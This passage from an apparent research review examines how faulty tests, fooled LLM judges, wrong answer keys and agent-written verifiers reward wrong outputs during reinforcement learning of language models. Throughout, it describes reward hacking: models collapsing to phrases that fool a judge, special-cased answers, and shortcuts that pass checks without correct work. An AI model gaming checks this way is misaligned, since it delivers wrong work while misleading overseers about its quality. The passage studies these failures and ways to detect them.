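A program counted as falsely rewarded if it passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster by task. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, which sometimes used illegal inputs or rejected correct code. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect verifiers and can't show how much a model would gain from tests without errors.

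The model did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Falsely rewarded programs made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early in the run and at the end, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. For the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Results were similar for a DeepSeek and a Llama model of about the same size, and the share of falsely rewarded programs also did not grow in runs of 800 steps.

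These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and brief training. Training improved the Qwen model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other held-out set, so there was little gain to lose, and a difference of 1.5 points would have been more than half of the typical gain. Zhang says the result does not show that leaky tests are harmless for larger models or longer runs.

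The paper's most useful result for developers may be that the errors were easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewards in training went to programs that failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half the false rewards. But the check needs a second, stronger verifier, which a newly generated task usually lacks.

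### Why the results don't conflict

In the arithmetic experiment, one shortcut worked on all 32,000 training problems, so what the model learned on one problem also worked on the next. MBPP's tests have different gaps for each task. A program that counts the wrong thing may pass one weak suite, but learning to write it doesn't help the model pass the others. The rewards for wrong programs push the model in many directions, so their combined effect is small, much like that of random errors. Clean training also raised accuracy by 65 to 77 points on the arithmetic problems, so errors could do far more damage there than on MBPP, where only two or three points could be lost.

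Shared shortcuts also occur with verifiers that researchers did not sabotage. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language model judge that was easily fooled by certain opening phrases. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs contained only "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Wrong answer keys do an intermediate kind of damage, because each one affects only one question but rewards exactly the mistake that the model tends to make. The survey cites a study that replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

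When a dataset takes its expected outputs from a vote among models, training can reward the voters' mistakes. If the model in training shares a mistake, it is rewarded for repeating it; otherwise its attempts fail, even the correct ones. In the survey's example of training on majority votes, only 37% of the voted answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts did not match the wrong voted answer. That protection weakens as a model learns to agree with the vote. In a longer run of majority-vote training, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

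### Training on different generated test suites

A few studies have trained the same model on different machine-written verifiers. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its system, RobustTests, prompts a language model to write programs that pass some but not all of a problem's existing tests, and then to write new inputs meant to make these nearly correct programs fail. A validator removes illegal inputs, a reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the system selects tests that catch different groups of wrong programs.

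Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,300 contest problems from CodeContests+, using a different test suite in each run. They generated the HardTests suite themselves by following the published method.

| Tests used as the reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75% | 35.41% |
| HardTests method | 65.25% | 35.65% |
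| CodeContests+ | 65.41% | 35.56% |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21% | 36.43% |
| RobustTests, same reward rule | 67.84% | 38.47% |
| RobustTests, with partial credit | 68.39% | 38.50% |

The first four suites gave nearly the same results, even though tests that a model writes directly usually contain more errors than those from a generator and a validator. One reason may be that the builders kept only problems that the model solved some of the time according to the CodeContests+ tests, which removes problems where that suite rejects every solution. RobustTests gave a larger gain, 2.4 points over CodeContests+ with the same reward rule, but the table gives only one score per suite.

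The last row adds partial credit. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none and up to 0.1 for anything in between. This helps when a suite contains a faulty test that every program fails, because correct programs still score slightly higher than wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these small differences into full-sized advantages. The same division magnifies differences that mean little. The extra gain on LiveCodeBench was only about half a point.

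Other comparisons have found benefits from better tests. HardTests reports that training with its tests gave better models than training with older ones, and Fu and colleagues report higher scores and more stable training with their own tests. In CURE and UTRL, two of the systems that train test writers, the solvers improved about as much with generated tests as with known ones. All of these results come from contest problems, where reference solutions or known tests had already removed many mistakes.

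There is much less evidence for longer tasks. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies of verifiers for agents. Arctic-SWE now provides one for software repair. Training with the strengthened tests produced the better model, but the study apparently used only one training run for each version of the tests.

### How far this carries over to verifiers written by agents

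An agent-written verifier is usually a fixed program, so nearly all its errors are persistent. An average J therefore describes a set of such verifiers poorly. One VerifierBench batch had an average J of about 0.59, but about a third of its verifiers rejected everything. The model would learn nothing from those verifiers' tasks, while the signal on the rest would be much stronger than an average of 0.59 would indicate. Random errors with the same average J would instead weaken the signal on every task.

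The effect of false acceptance is harder to predict. If each verifier has a different gap, training may go as it did on MBPP, with inflated rewards and little lasting harm. But one agent often writes thousands of verifiers from the same templates, and it may make the same omission in many of them. In the CUA-Gym task with 50 expenses, a spreadsheet full of zeros could get full marks because the verifier checked the formulas and colours but not the amounts. If many verifiers in a training set skip the amounts, a model could learn to produce the right layout without entering the correct amounts. This would be much closer to the "python" experiment than to MBPP.

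No experiment has yet shown how often verifier errors teach a model to take shortcuts. CUA-Gym's models improved by about eight to ten points on an outside benchmark, so any shortcuts they learned did not cancel out the gains from training. The wrong fixes that Rajan found in data used to train a coding model included special-cased answers and ordinary incomplete work. Only special-casing looks like a habit that would also pass checks on other tasks.

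Verifier errors could also affect larger models differently. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse in a model with 32 billion parameters, but only on arithmetic. Stronger models may find shortcuts that small ones never try. In Rajan's audit, a newer attacker hacked more than twice as many tasks as an older one. But a stronger model also solves more tasks without shortcuts, and frequent correct work can crowd out a shortcut that is rare or unreliable.

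Mathematical corrections for verifier errors are unlikely to solve the problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the verifier gives the wrong verdict and adjusts the training signal accordingly, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

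Occasional use of a trusted verifier worked better in the arithmetic experiment. Using an exact check on one step in ten made the plateaus temporary. The models still used the words that guaranteed a pass, but combined them with correct work. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact check on every second step. For office or software tasks, that would mean building trusted verifiers for a large share of the training set, which is the expense that agent-written verifiers are supposed to avoid. Developers could at least use a smaller set of such tasks, kept out of training, to detect when the reward is rising but the quality of the work is not.
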